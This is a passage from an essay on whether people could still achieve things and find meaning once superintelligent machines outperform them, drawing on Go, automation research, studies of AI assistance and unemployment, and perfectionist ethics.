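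The openings have also become more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied standard corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. For fifteen years the four most popular patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total. After players got access to a strong program in 2017, that share rose to 37 per cent. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never appeared before, and it soon accounted for 18.7 per cent. The chance that two randomly chosen corners showed the same pattern rose from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 20.

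The two studies are compatible, because Shin and colleagues looked at moves across the whole board, and players can combine a few fashionable corner patterns in new ways. Choi and colleagues also found that players spent less time on the corners and more on the later stages, which they could not prepare with a machine, so some originality may have moved to later in the game. The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of players and 52.6 per cent of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because the programs do not explain their choices, so only the best players can make full use of them.

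Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that by 2026 professionals trained with KataGo every day and tended to copy its moves instead of developing their own style. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, chose the same move as the AI more than 37 per cent of the time. This figure may not mean much by itself, because professionals since 1950 had agreed with KataGo on about 40 per cent of their early moves, often long before the program existed. The sharp rise in the popularity of a few patterns is better evidence of copying.

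In July 2026, to mark ten years since Lee's match, Shin played three games against KataGo on live television. He said beforehand that nobody could now beat AI in an even game, so he began with two stones on the board, an advantage that Lantz, in *Go Lives*, compares to roughly one extra move. *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, in International Business Times Australia, reports that he lost the first game from a winning position, won the second after nearly five hours and led comfortably throughout the third. He earned 250 million won (about $180,000). The handicap meant that either side could win, even though KataGo is far stronger than any person. Shin did not think his victory compared with Lee's one win, which came without a handicap.

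Lee's own views are mixed. In July 2024 he told The New York Times that the awe people used to have for originality had largely gone, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. In March 2026 he went back to the hotel where he had lost to AlphaGo to try a Go program that an AI system had just built in about twenty minutes. He thought it was probably stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. But in The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* he says that every move in the history of Go carried a player's personality and emotions, that AI has neither, and that "the human game can continue".

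### Science, art and care

Human players kept their place in Go and chess because the rules exclude machines and the audience prefers people. Scientists cannot count on either, because excluding machines from medical research would delay cures, and few readers would prefer a paper that took longer because humans did the research. Google DeepMind always treated Go as practice for speeding up scientific breakthroughs, which it calls its real goal in its retrospective (Google DeepMind, 2026).

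The evidence from Go about learning applies better to research. Go professionals improved by studying a machine that they could not beat and that did not explain its moves, and mathematicians may improve in the same way by working through machine proofs. They may also converge on the methods that machines use most, as Go players did when playing in the corners. But a Go player can use what she has learned to win her next game against another person, whereas a biologist cannot be the first to answer a question that a machine has already answered.

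Art is safer than science in one respect, because a machine that wrote better novels would not show that other novelists had made mistakes. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, points out that Go has fixed rules and a single reward at the end, for winning or losing, which is why machines could turn what Lee had learned as an art into something with right answers. Novels have no such score. But novelists, like scientists, aren't protected by rules as tournament players are, and readers who only want a good story could get it from the machine.

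Comparisons with games are least useful for understanding care. A nurse's skill matters because it helps the patient, whereas Bolt's time over 400 metres would be just as impressive if nobody watched. Care resembles chess only where people want it from a particular person, as Wolf's brother presumably wants it from his sister.

Go and chess players also lost their supremacy in one activity while the rest of life stayed as it was. After he retired, Lee wrote books, designed board games and taught at a university, and he told Yeon that he was still looking for his main pursuit. Segye Ilbo's *이세돌 "알파고, AI 시대 미리 보여준 사건"* reports his view in March 2026 that AI is overwhelming where the rules are clear, as in Go, but that only people can set the direction and make the final judgement according to their values. A superintelligence would by definition also be better than Lee at writing books and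 designing board games, and probably at much of the judging. People could still decide what they wanted, but someone who lost one pursuit to a machine could not find another in which humans were still the best.

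## Will people still have the opportunity and the will to achieve?

A person can achieve something without being the best at anything, but she needs a task worth doing and has to want to do it herself even when a machine would be quicker. O'Brien predicts that cheap machine research and art will weaken people's incentives and then their skills. Nobody can test this prediction on a superintelligence, but automation has already changed a lot of paid work, and researchers have begun to measure how AI help affects its users.

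### What automation takes from a worker

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, name four things that determine how much somebody has achieved at work. The first is the value of the output. The second is the person's causal contribution, which has to be more than luck. Bill Gates was very lucky but also wrote important software, whereas a lottery winner only bought a ticket. The third is the person's effort and sacrifice, including the years of training that let a professional run a marathon with less strain than a beginner. The fourth is whether the person took on the task voluntarily, though somebody who finished a marathon at gunpoint would still have achieved something.

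They add that nobody can earn more praise by making a task harder for no reason. Taken strictly, this would mean that playing golf well is not an achievement. But they accept that Lee Sedol's Go titles were achievements, because winning them took excellence even though the result was neither good nor bad.

When a machine takes over a whole job, the worker loses everything she could have achieved in it. Danaher and Nyholm are more interested in people who keep their jobs and work alongside machines. Some maintain the machines, as a road crew maintains a musician's equipment, and so play only a supporting part in producing something valuable. Others follow a machine's instructions, like Amazon warehouse workers who walk routes planned by software. The work also tends to take less effort, since an Uber driver no longer has to search for customers or work out the way. Drivers may reply that they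 now work longer hours and try harder to please their passengers. Danaher and Nyholm answer that the longer hours may only reflect worse pay, and that extra effort adds little to the drivers' achievement if it goes into a less valuable task.

People who direct machines keep more of the credit, like engineers who design a car for robots to build. But few workers have such jobs, and even they can lose their causal connection to the result. For example, AlphaGo's programmers did not work out its winning moves.

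In a post-instrumental world, machines would maintain and direct each other, so every job would fall under the case that Danaher and Nyholm treat only briefly, as uncomplicated. Of their four conditions for achievement, only voluntariness would improve, since nobody would have to work for a living.

They suggest four remedies and raise doubts about most of them. Employers could emphasise other good things about work, such as autonomy, mastery of a skill and the company of colleagues. But autonomy is not worth much to someone who staples paper all day, and an automated workplace may have fewer colleagues and more surveillance. Factories could leave part of each product for people to make their own, as the furniture company Sticks does by finishing every piece with hand-drawn artwork. Workers could also learn to take pride in what their team produces, although this may mean little to people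 with minor roles in it. Finally, people could look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or family projects, but machines might create the same gaps there.

Hand-drawn furniture would survive superintelligence best, because a customer who wants something a person drew cannot get it from a machine. Its survival would depend on enough customers caring who drew it, and nobody knows how many would.

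### Gaps in one place and gains in another

Danaher and Nyholm modelled the achievement gap on the "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody is fairly to blame. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, reports an objection by Tigard, who thinks the two problems have different structures. After a fatal accident, the family may rightly feel that someone should answer for it, and find nobody. But when a machine designs an excellent car on its own, no engineer is denied praise she deserves, because no engineer designed it. So the automated factory need not contain a gap of this kind. The biologist, however, was not complaining about a lack of thanks, and Scripter notes that Tigard still concedes that people may miss opportunities to achieve something at work.

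Scripter has a different objection. He accepts that automation removes some opportunities for achievement at work. The serious worry is that it reduces them on balance, but he thinks nobody has established the premise this needs, that automation will destroy more opportunities than it creates.

Scripter's main example is medical diagnosis. Suppose an AI program lets a doctor in a remote village recognise cancers as accurately as a specialist. The specialist's hard-won skill counts for less, but many ordinary doctors can now heal patients they would have lost. Scripter calls this achievement spread. He calls it achievement swap when a machine frees people for other tasks that are also achievements. An economist told him that statistical software had automated most of the difficult and onerous calculation in empirical research and left more time for the conceptual work of building models, which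 is also difficult but more enjoyable. Cash machines similarly left bank tellers more time to give advice.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the program takes over 50 difficult diagnoses a year from each of ten specialists, and 200 village doctors each cure five more patients with it. The specialists lose 500 achievements and the village doctors gain up to 1,000. But the extra patients recovered because the program recognised their illness, and the same doctors, with the same skills, would have lost them a year earlier. If the doctors deserve half the credit, the gain only equals the loss, and if they deserve less, opportunities for achievement have fallen. Scripter counts the cures because they are valuable results that would not have happened otherwise. Under Danaher and Nyholm's conditions, the doctors' causal contribution also matters.

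Scripter imagines a company that develops a technology with which anyone can cure any disease by touch, and he agrees that people who used it might achieve nothing. He says real doctors are different because diagnosis is only one step towards healing and the other steps remain hard. This is right about the doctors he has in mind, and he limits the claim to the near and middle term. A superintelligence would be much more like the healing touch, except that no person would need to administer the cure.

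Some early evidence fits his picture of achievement spreading. Choudhuri and Houck (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 software developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before. Of these, 36.9 per cent described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12.4 per cent described new kinds of work, mostly building for and directing AI agents. Another 45 per cent described doing familiar work faster. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI. Choudhuri and Houck also found that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to judge it themselves. Achievement can spread or shift in this way only while machines are worse than people at something that matters.

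Scripter also thinks Danaher and Nyholm have misdescribed the warehouse. Choosing a route between shelves was never much of an achievement, and fetching goods at high speed is still physically hard, so it might count as an achievement on Bradford's theory. The worker has instead lost control over her own movements, which Scripter calls an autonomy gap. The distinction matters in practice because a manager who thought the problem was a lack of achievement might give prizes to the fastest pickers and leave the surveillance as it was.

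### Protein folding and the cost of being good

Scripter's examples assume that people go on working. Karlan thinks the real danger to achievement is that people will stop attempting difficult things in some fields altogether. He calls this displacement, and his test case is protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape. Working out the shape from the sequence of amino acids used to take skill and ingenuity, because small local effects made the task impossible to reduce to rules. The program AlphaFold can now predict many of these shapes accurately.

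Karlan does not think that programs that predict protein structures make the human skill less worth having. But universities paid people for that skill because biologists needed the structures. Once programs supply them, anyone can still learn to predict protein structures for its own sake, though universities will probably not pay for it.

If the wealth from superintelligence is shared, as the argument assumes, an expert in protein folding won't need a salary, but she will still need teachers and other people who can tell good work from bad. Chess kept its clubs and audience after computers could beat the best players, but predicting the shapes of proteins never drew much of an audience. Skills that survived only because they were useful are therefore more at risk than skills people enjoy or watch.

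Karlan also expects access to achievement to become more unequal. Training to a high standard is expensive, and those who can afford it are likely to get the best AI tutors too. Two people may try equally hard and end up as far apart as the brother and sister poets. He compares this to motor racing, where a young driver needs a lot of money before her talent counts. The effect would be worst where success means beating others, as in Go or competition for graduate places.

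He allowed that inequality would grow less if the technology were cheap and helped weaker learners catch up, but he doubted that free equivalents of AlphaGo would appear soon. In Go, at least, he seems to have been too pessimistic, since students at an ordinary Go school could consult a strong program during a game. It is less clear whether cheap AI helps weaker learners catch up. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which less educated participants who had used an AI assistant did modestly better on later questions without it. They still scored 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) below the more educated participants. Among Go professionals, the strongest players benefited most from the machines.

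A generous superintelligence could give every child an excellent tutor, which would end much of the inequality that Karlan fears. His argument is most worrying for the years before then, while companies still charge for the best systems.

### What happens when the help stops

The best evidence about whether people keep trying comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three online experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers and some without. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting it right, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

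| Task | Participants analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, others | Effect size | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, others | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

Measured in standard deviations, these effects are small to medium by the usual convention. The largest, from the first experiment, is also the least reliable because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. That removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, since the assistant could answer for people who were bad at fractions. When the researchers tested everyone before the AI appeared, the effect on solving fell by more than half, and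 the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

Results also varied with how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had an assistant. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about fractions from the start.

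Another set of four experiments, described in Fortune (2025), measured motivation directly. Suqing Wu and four other researchers gave 3,500 people office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a subordinate's performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone, while others had no help with either. The researchers reported an 11 per cent decline in intrinsic motivation (interest in doing something for its own sake) and a 20 per cent increase in boredom. Few people would consider writing a performance review an achievement, so losing interest in it is weak evidence about people's interest in music or mathematics.

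Liu and colleagues offer an explanation that would apply more widely. People who have watched a machine finish a task in seconds come to expect tasks to take seconds, so working alone feels more laborious than before. They then turn to the machine more often, and working alone feels even slower. If this is right, the will to achieve could weaken even in people who value achievement as much as ever.

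### Skill, ownership and pride

Other studies have found losses of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help, and varied the cost of each request. People asked more often when help was cheaper. Those who asked did worse afterwards than those who did not, and people who reasoned more for themselves improved more.

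*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several more studies. High-school students with unrestricted AI did better while practising mathematics but worse when they later worked alone. A tutor program that guided students step by step largely prevented this harm. Programmers who used AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. Among doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel, detection without AI fell from 28.4 per cent before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards. That study only compared two periods, so other things may have changed between them. It is still the most worrying result, because these were trained professionals.

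The experiment with more and less educated participants found no harm to either group after the assistant was taken away. Much of the disagreement between the studies probably comes from differences in their tasks and in the kind of help they offered. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that records of AI use show what people produce with it but not what they could do alone, while controlled studies cover narrow groups. Nobody yet knows whether AI is eroding skill formation across a whole population.

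People may also care less about work that a machine has largely done. Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. According to *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), research on Wikipedia and shared documents shows that how people divide joint writing affects whether they feel pride in it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews studies in which people felt less ownership when they edited an AI's writing than when the AI edited theirs. When an AI wrote a whole postcard for them, they felt little ownership but still did not name the AI as its author.

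*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that leaving people passive in the early, creative stages can reduce their satisfaction and the quality of the work, and that stronger writers may suffer more. Patel, the novelist who chose between a machine's drafts, would probably be less proud of her book than Smith or Jones would be of theirs, and the better a writer she was, the more she might miss writing it herself.

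Pride is imperfect evidence of achievement, though. Writing longer instructions to an AI can make people feel that the text it produces is more their own. Perhaps they are right, since they have contributed more thought. But a designer who wanted contented users could also look for tricks that strengthen this feeling without giving them more to do.

### From fifteen minutes of help to total help

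In most of these experiments, people had help for a short time and the researchers tested them soon afterwards. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects would last even a few hours, or whether daily use would make them fade or grow. Go professionals have trained with machines for years and play better openings than before, but they compete for a living, so they have strong reasons to keep their own skills.

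The tests also measure skills that would matter less in a post-instrumental world. A doctor who misses growths without AI can harm patients when the AI fails, but if machines examined every patient reliably, her lost skill would harm nobody. The loss would matter only if the skill were good in itself or if she needed it for something she had chosen to do.

The results on persistence are more relevant. Nothing depended on the fractions in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but people who had never had the assistant still attempted about nine in ten of them or more. This is encouraging because it suggests that people will make an effort at something useless when they have no easier way in view. In a post-instrumental world, everyone would always have an easier way in view. However, the participants had not chosen to do fractions, and the researchers took the assistant away without warning from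 those who had it. None of these studies tested people who had decided to do without help, as a climber does when turning down a helicopter.

Children are the harder case, because they have to learn many skills before they are old enough to choose a project that needs them. A woman of twenty can't decide to work through a proof unaided if she never learned fractions and then algebra. A machine tutor that gave hints and held back the answers could have taught her, as the one in the high-school study did, but somebody would have had to insist that she use it. Parents can now tell a child that she will need fractions one day, but in a post-instrumental world they could say only that she might come to enjoy what fractions lead to. Many ten-year-olds would not find that a good reason.

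## What people lose when they are no longer needed: the evidence

Unemployed people are the closest example we have of people who are no longer needed, and researchers have studied them for almost a century. On average they feel worse than people with jobs. But they have also lost their wages, and people who were already unhappy are more likely to lose their jobs. A generous superintelligence would leave everyone with an income, so the most useful studies separate the effect of losing work from the effect of losing pay.

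### Work against cash in a refugee camp

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, ran an experiment of this kind with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal jobs. They randomly assigned the refugees to three groups for eight weeks. The control group received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering a short survey. A second group received 450 taka a week for the same survey, enough to at least double what a refugee could consume. The third group earned an average of 450 taka a week by working about three days a week, two and a half hours a day. These workers walked round their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what fifteen of their neighbours were doing, which they understood would help charities provide better services.

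Work raised an index of mental and social wellbeing by 0.21 units. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be chance, though it did make people more satisfied with their lives. The workers' depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 in a separate trial that gave refugees in the camps a year of weekly counselling. After the eight weeks, about 70 per cent of the workers were willing to work another week unpaid. About 55 per cent still preferred this to being paid 200 taka to answer a survey, about what the average participant had saved.

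Hussam and colleagues looked for what had made the difference. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days did not help, and people who had been idle for most of the day gained no more than others. The clearest change was that workers rated their value to their families more highly, which suggests that being needed may have helped, but this effect came almost entirely from men. Women rated themselves higher whether they got a job or only cash, while men who got only cash seemed to rate themselves lower. In a community that expects men to provide, unearned money may have hurt the men's pride. Such expectations could change in a world where nobody earned a living.

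The workers also knew that chance had given them the job and that their neighbours could have done it just as well, so people evidently don't have to be irreplaceable to benefit from work. But the experiment had no group who did the same rounds knowing that nobody would use the results, so it cannot show whether the workers benefited from being useful or only from earning money. Hussam and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and warn against applying it to very different people. About 78 per cent of participants had symptoms of depression at the start, and many had lost family or friends in the violence they fled.

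They note that the weak effect of cash agrees with recent reviews of cash transfers and mental health. But most people who receive an unconditional income can still look for work, so trials of such payments usually measure the effect of extra money. The refugees who received only cash had hardly any jobs open to them, so their results are better evidence about income without work.

### The village that lost its factory

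Marienthal, a village near Vienna, lost its textile factory in 1929, and more than two years later three-quarters of its families were living on unemployment relief. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes what people did with their free time. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and acquired more books. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by 60 per cent, despite a cheap rate for the unemployed. The park that people had been proud of grew wild. The manager of the theatre club said the actors had much more time but had lost interest.

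Jahoda later argued that a job supplies several things besides money, which Bähr et al. (2022) list as purposes beyond one's own, status and identity, regular contact with people outside the family, activity that one has to do, and a timetable for the day, the week and the year. None of these obviously requires work that anybody needs. A choir preparing for a concert has a shared purpose, regular rehearsals and a place for each singer. But Marienthal already had clubs of this kind, and they declined when the factory closed, which makes the choir example less encouraging about a post-instrumental world.

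Poverty may explain a good deal of that. Incomes had fallen to about a quarter of normal wages, and people were eating horse meat and sometimes cats. Jahoda and colleagues classed 23 per cent of families as unbroken, 70 per cent as resigned and 7 per cent as broken. The unbroken families, who still had plans and looked for work, had more money on average than the broken ones. But money did not explain every difference. Two of the families each had two children, a garden plot and almost the same relief payment. In one, the husband held a political post, people were always coming to him for advice, and he was optimistic. In the other, the husband had written 130 job applications without a single reply, and he spent half the day in bed to save on breakfast and heating. The first man may have been optimistic because people still needed him, though he may simply have been more cheerful by temperament.

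Marienthal offers a similar comparison, between men and women. The researchers noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often, so they hid and timed them with a stopwatch. The women had lost their wages too, but they still had households to run. Walking speed is a crude measure, and housework did not make the women content. One of them, whom Hussam and colleagues quote, had a family that needed her but missed the company of other people at the factory, because "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

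### How little work seems to be enough

Modern survey data suggest that a small amount of work provides much of the mental health benefit of having a job. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues used a British survey of about 85,000 working-age people from 2009 to 2018. They compared the same people's mental health with and without a job, adjusting for household income and health. The table shows how much better people scored on a 36-point scale when they worked than when they were unemployed or economically inactive (out of work for reasons such as illness or looking after a family).

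| Hours of work a week | Men, compared with unemployment | Women, compared with unemployment | Men, compared with inactivity | Women, compared with inactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Over 16, up to 20 | 1.45 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Over 36, up to 40 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

A job of up to eight hours a week gave unemployed women about 80 per cent of the mental health gain from a full-time job, and unemployed men about 60 per cent. The three estimates for men who had been economically inactive are too uncertain to rule out no effect. Women's life satisfaction rose reliably only when they worked between 20 and 24 hours a week. The mental health gains are small, at one or two points out of 36, and some people may have taken jobs because they were already recovering. To check for this, Kamerāde and colleagues tested whether people's earlier mental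 health predicted their later hours, and in most cases it did not.

They conclude that if paid work becomes scarce, sharing out the hours would protect people better than a basic income. The refugees' job, which took about seven and a half hours a week, is consistent with this. If this is right, people could lose most of their working hours without much harm. That is good news for the years in which machines do most of the work, but it is less helpful for a post-instrumental world, where even an eight-hour week would exist only for the worker's sake.

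### Jobless among people with jobs

People without work today live among people who have it, and this makes their unhappiness hard to interpret. Scripter cites the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who says that modern culture forces people who lose their jobs to see themselves as "freeloaders". He also cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who studied the rise in deaths from despair in the United States. They blame lost income less than the loss of marriage, community and self-respect that followed the loss of jobs. Much of this harm depends on a society organised around work, and nobody could be a freeloader if no human labour supported anybody.

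There was some of this even in Marienthal, where most people lost their work together. The researchers collected school essays on unemployment, and 16 per cent of the children from the surrounding villages wrote that they were glad their own parents still had jobs.

Retirement is a better test, because hardly anybody blames a pensioner for not working. Paul and Batinic (2009), in *The need for work*, surveyed 998 Germans about the things on Jahoda's list. Retired people, students and homemakers reported about as much status as people with jobs, but less structure to their time, less social contact, less shared purpose and less activity. On these last four measures, even unskilled manual workers were better off than people without jobs. So stigma does not seem to explain the whole difference. But having less of these things does not necessarily mean being unhappy, since a retired person may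 want fewer appointments. The group also included homemakers, whose families need them, so the answers about purpose are not a pure measure of being needed.

Many people who inherit enough money never to work still run charities, bring up children or sit on committees. They are useful to others, as a retired man is when he looks after his grandchildren, so they may not be a closer match for people who are no longer needed.

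### The transition generation

The usual consolation for people who lose their work is that there are other, perhaps better, sources of meaning. Daniel Susskind, an economist who has written about a world without work, adds that people tend to find meaning in whatever takes up most of their time, so a society without jobs would find it elsewhere. Scripter accepts that the link between work and meaning depends on circumstances, but he thinks this is why the consolation fails people who grew up in a society organized around work.

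His argument starts from the claim that meaning is "thick", by which he means that a person builds it up over her life. He draws on Samuel Mortimer, who thinks work is meaningful because of the worker's commitment to it. He also draws on Michael Cholbi, who holds that a life is meaningful when a person welcomes a future lived under her "practical identity", the description under which she values herself, and on Bernard Williams, who wrote of "ground projects" that give someone a reason to go on living. On any of these views, a worker cannot simply decide to move the meaning of one activity to another, any more than he can decide to love somebody else's children as his own.

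Scripter calls the result the accessibility problem. Suppose self-driving lorries replace a driver who thinks of himself as a trucker and loves life on the road. His town may have a choir, and singing in it may be a better way to spend an evening than driving through the night. But he can't sing, he has never wanted to, and nothing in his life has prepared him to care about it. The habits that let him find meaning in driving may even get in his way. A basic income, which Scripter suspects people will need, would pay his rent but would not replace what he has lost. New jobs for other people would not help him either.

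AI could make such losses worse than earlier machines did by removing sources of meaning more suddenly and more completely. Scripter calls a sudden loss a "meaning whack", which gives people no time to adapt. The loss of a whole kind of activity is a "meaning wipe", which leaves them nothing similar to move to. The trucker could once have joined another haulage firm, but he could not do so if self-driving lorries arrived everywhere within a few years.

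This explains why the same loss destroys one person and hardly troubles another, a difference that averages hide. The man in Marienthal who wrote 130 applications had been unusually ambitious and proud of his ability. But Scripter's evidence doesn't show that the loss can never be made up. He accepts that people form new identities, sometimes quite suddenly, though he says that the change may be slow and that some people, nobody knows how many, may never complete it. Under the theory, losing an activity also counts as a loss whatever the activity was worth. A whaler who loved whaling lost his ground project when his country banned it, but few people would call that a reason to bring whaling back. Scripter notes that one could require the project to be worthwhile, which would exclude the whaler's case but not the trucker's.

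He limits his claim to the transition to a society without work, and concedes that the harm may not arise where nobody has worked for a long time. The people who live through the transition would therefore bear most of the harm. If machines ended most disease, a trucker displaced at fifty might live for many more decades, which would give him more time to miss driving but also more time to find something else to do.

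### How to tell a lasting loss from a passing one

Unemployment figures alone cannot show whether the loss would outlive the people who remember work. To find out, researchers would have to follow different age groups in a place that had automated nearly all its work and shared the wealth. They could compare people who were fifty when the change came, people who were fifteen, and people born afterwards with similar people in a country that still worked. If the transition caused the loss, it should be smaller in the younger groups and close to zero among those born later, and it should shrink over the years in people who lived through the change. If the people born later still lacked something that their counterparts had, such as purpose, the loss would look lasting.

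No such place exists, but researchers could test part of the question now by repeating Hussam and colleagues' experiment with one more group, who would do the same rounds for the same pay after learning that a machine had already counted their neighbours more accurately. If these workers felt as well as the workers who weren't told this, then activity and earnings would probably explain the benefit, and useless jobs could provide it. If they felt no better than the people who got only cash, being useful would seem to matter in itself, though learning that a machine had beaten them might also have discouraged them.

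Researchers could offer people born into an automated society a choice like the one the refugees had between unpaid work and easy money. People could have a week in which somebody really needed their help if they gave up something else they wanted. This would be a better test than only asking how satisfied they are, since they may have adapted to not being needed. If most of them took the week, that would be strong evidence that the wish to be needed outlasts the generation that had jobs. If they turned it down, they would probably not be suffering from the loss.

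## Do achievements by machines count?

The biologist, the doctor and the trucker would each lose something from their own lives. But step 4 of the argument is about the whole world, which would also contain the machines. If excellent science and art are good wherever they occur, machines that did far more of both would add value, and perfectionism could count in favour of superintelligence.

A cure is worth as much whether a person or a machine finds it, so everyone can agree that what machines make has value. The dispute is about process value, the worth of the activity of finding or making something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "nonhumanistic perfectionism" for views on which great art and science have value beyond any effect on human lives.

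*Coopting Artificial Achievement* (Sharadin 2023) praises the achievements of machines, which other writers have met with concern or sorrow. Sharadin expects a boom in these achievements to bring a boom in public value, meaning value that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A theorem has this kind of value, but being the first to prove it does not. The world could therefore gain a great deal of public value while people lose what the biologist lost.

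### Whose excellence counts

On a humanist view, the good is the development of human nature, so the excellence of machines does not count towards it. People exercise some of their capacities when they listen well to a machine's symphony, but the machine's composing adds nothing to the good. If people in a world where machines create and humans watch develop their reason and will less than they do now, that world contains less excellence than ours, however good the music is.

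The humanist has to explain why being human matters so much. If our achievements are good because we exercise our wills in them, then the achievements of Karlan's aliens, who exercise their wills as we do, must be good for the same reason. To deny this, the humanist has to say that the value depends on belonging to our species, which is hard to believe given that these aliens write poetry.

Another view is that the good for any being is to flourish as the kind of being it is. A spider that spins sound webs flourishes as a spider. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think that digital minds, meaning machines with conscious experiences, desires and the capacity to reason and decide for themselves, could flourish too. Such a mind could have a telos, Aristotle's word for a being's natural end, which might come from its maker's intentions or from the process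 that produced it. On this view, the people who watch would be worse off and the machines that create would be doing well, but it is left open how far the machines' flourishing makes up for the people's loss.

It also makes flourishing easy to produce. An engineer could build a mind whose only purpose was to count to ten, and it would flourish completely within seconds. If that were as good as Darwin's flourishing, people could improve the world without limit by building more such minds. If the counting mind's flourishing is worth much less, something besides each being's own nature determines how much its flourishing is worth.

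On an impartial view, excellence counts equally wherever it occurs. Suppose human excellence now totals 100 units and would fall to 30 if machines took over, while the machines contributed 1,000. A humanist, who counts only human excellence, sees a fall from 100 to 30, but an impartial perfectionist sees a rise from 100 to 1,030. Someone who thinks each kind of being has its own good sees 30 on a human scale and 1,000 on a machine scale, and cannot add them.

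The impartial view also reverses the perfectionist's strongest argument for a net loss, which gave great discoveries much more weight than comfort, or even absolute priority over it. If machines' discoveries count, the same weighting favours superintelligence, because machines would make the greatest ones. If an improvement counts for more the more perfect a being already is, improving a brilliant machine a little would be better than improving a human beginner by the same amount. On one reading of Nietzsche, only a few great individuals have any weight, and humans would have none because those individuals would all be machines.

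The Encyclopedia points out that a perfectionism that aims only at the greatest total perfection could in principle require sacrificing people with little potential for the sake of those with more. Shulman and Bostrom draw a similar conclusion from simple utilitarianism, which would require people to give all their resources to the digital minds that benefit most from them, and to let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Generous machines would not ask for this, but an impartial perfectionist still has to explain why it would be wrong, and probably has to appeal to moral principles other than perfection, such as respect for persons.

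### From AlphaGo to the agents of 2026

The impartial view favours superintelligence only if machines can achieve things. Karlan doubts that AlphaGo achieved anything when it beat Lee Sedol, because it seems to fail both of Bradford's conditions for achievement, difficulty and competence. Learning Go was not difficult for it in any obvious sense, since it could play millions of games in the time a person takes to play tens or hundreds. It also seemed to lack the beliefs and desires it would need to act for reasons, so it did not competently cause its victory in the way an agent does.

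*Artificial achievements* (2023) argues that AlphaGo's victory had the essential features of an achievement and that the achievement belonged to the program itself. But if achievements are valuable because they exercise distinctively human capacities, as Bradford holds, an achievement by a machine might have no value.

Karlan's own arguments weaken his first reason. If his swamp violinist can achieve something without any struggle, AlphaGo's ease does not disqualify it. On Hirji's theory, a program might qualify through reason or creativity instead of the will. Karlan also rejects Bradford's definition of competence as having justified true beliefs and prefers one based on an agent's capacities and dispositions. AlphaGo certainly had the capacity to win at Go, so the remaining question is whether it was an agent. Karlan sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't be one, but he relies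 on the near-consensus, at the time he wrote, that existing machine-learning algorithms lacked most of what agency requires.

That consensus is less secure for the AI agents of 2026. People give them a goal, and they work on it for hours, dividing it into steps, running into errors and trying other approaches. They often fail. The model behind OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts failed on most of the problems it attempted, so in that sense the problems were hard for it.

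Bradford measures difficulty by effort, however, and trying again doesn't necessarily take effort. A mathematician who starts over after her tenth failure has to overcome tiredness, doubt and the wish to do something else. As far as anyone knows, an AI agent starting its eleventh attempt has nothing like that to overcome.

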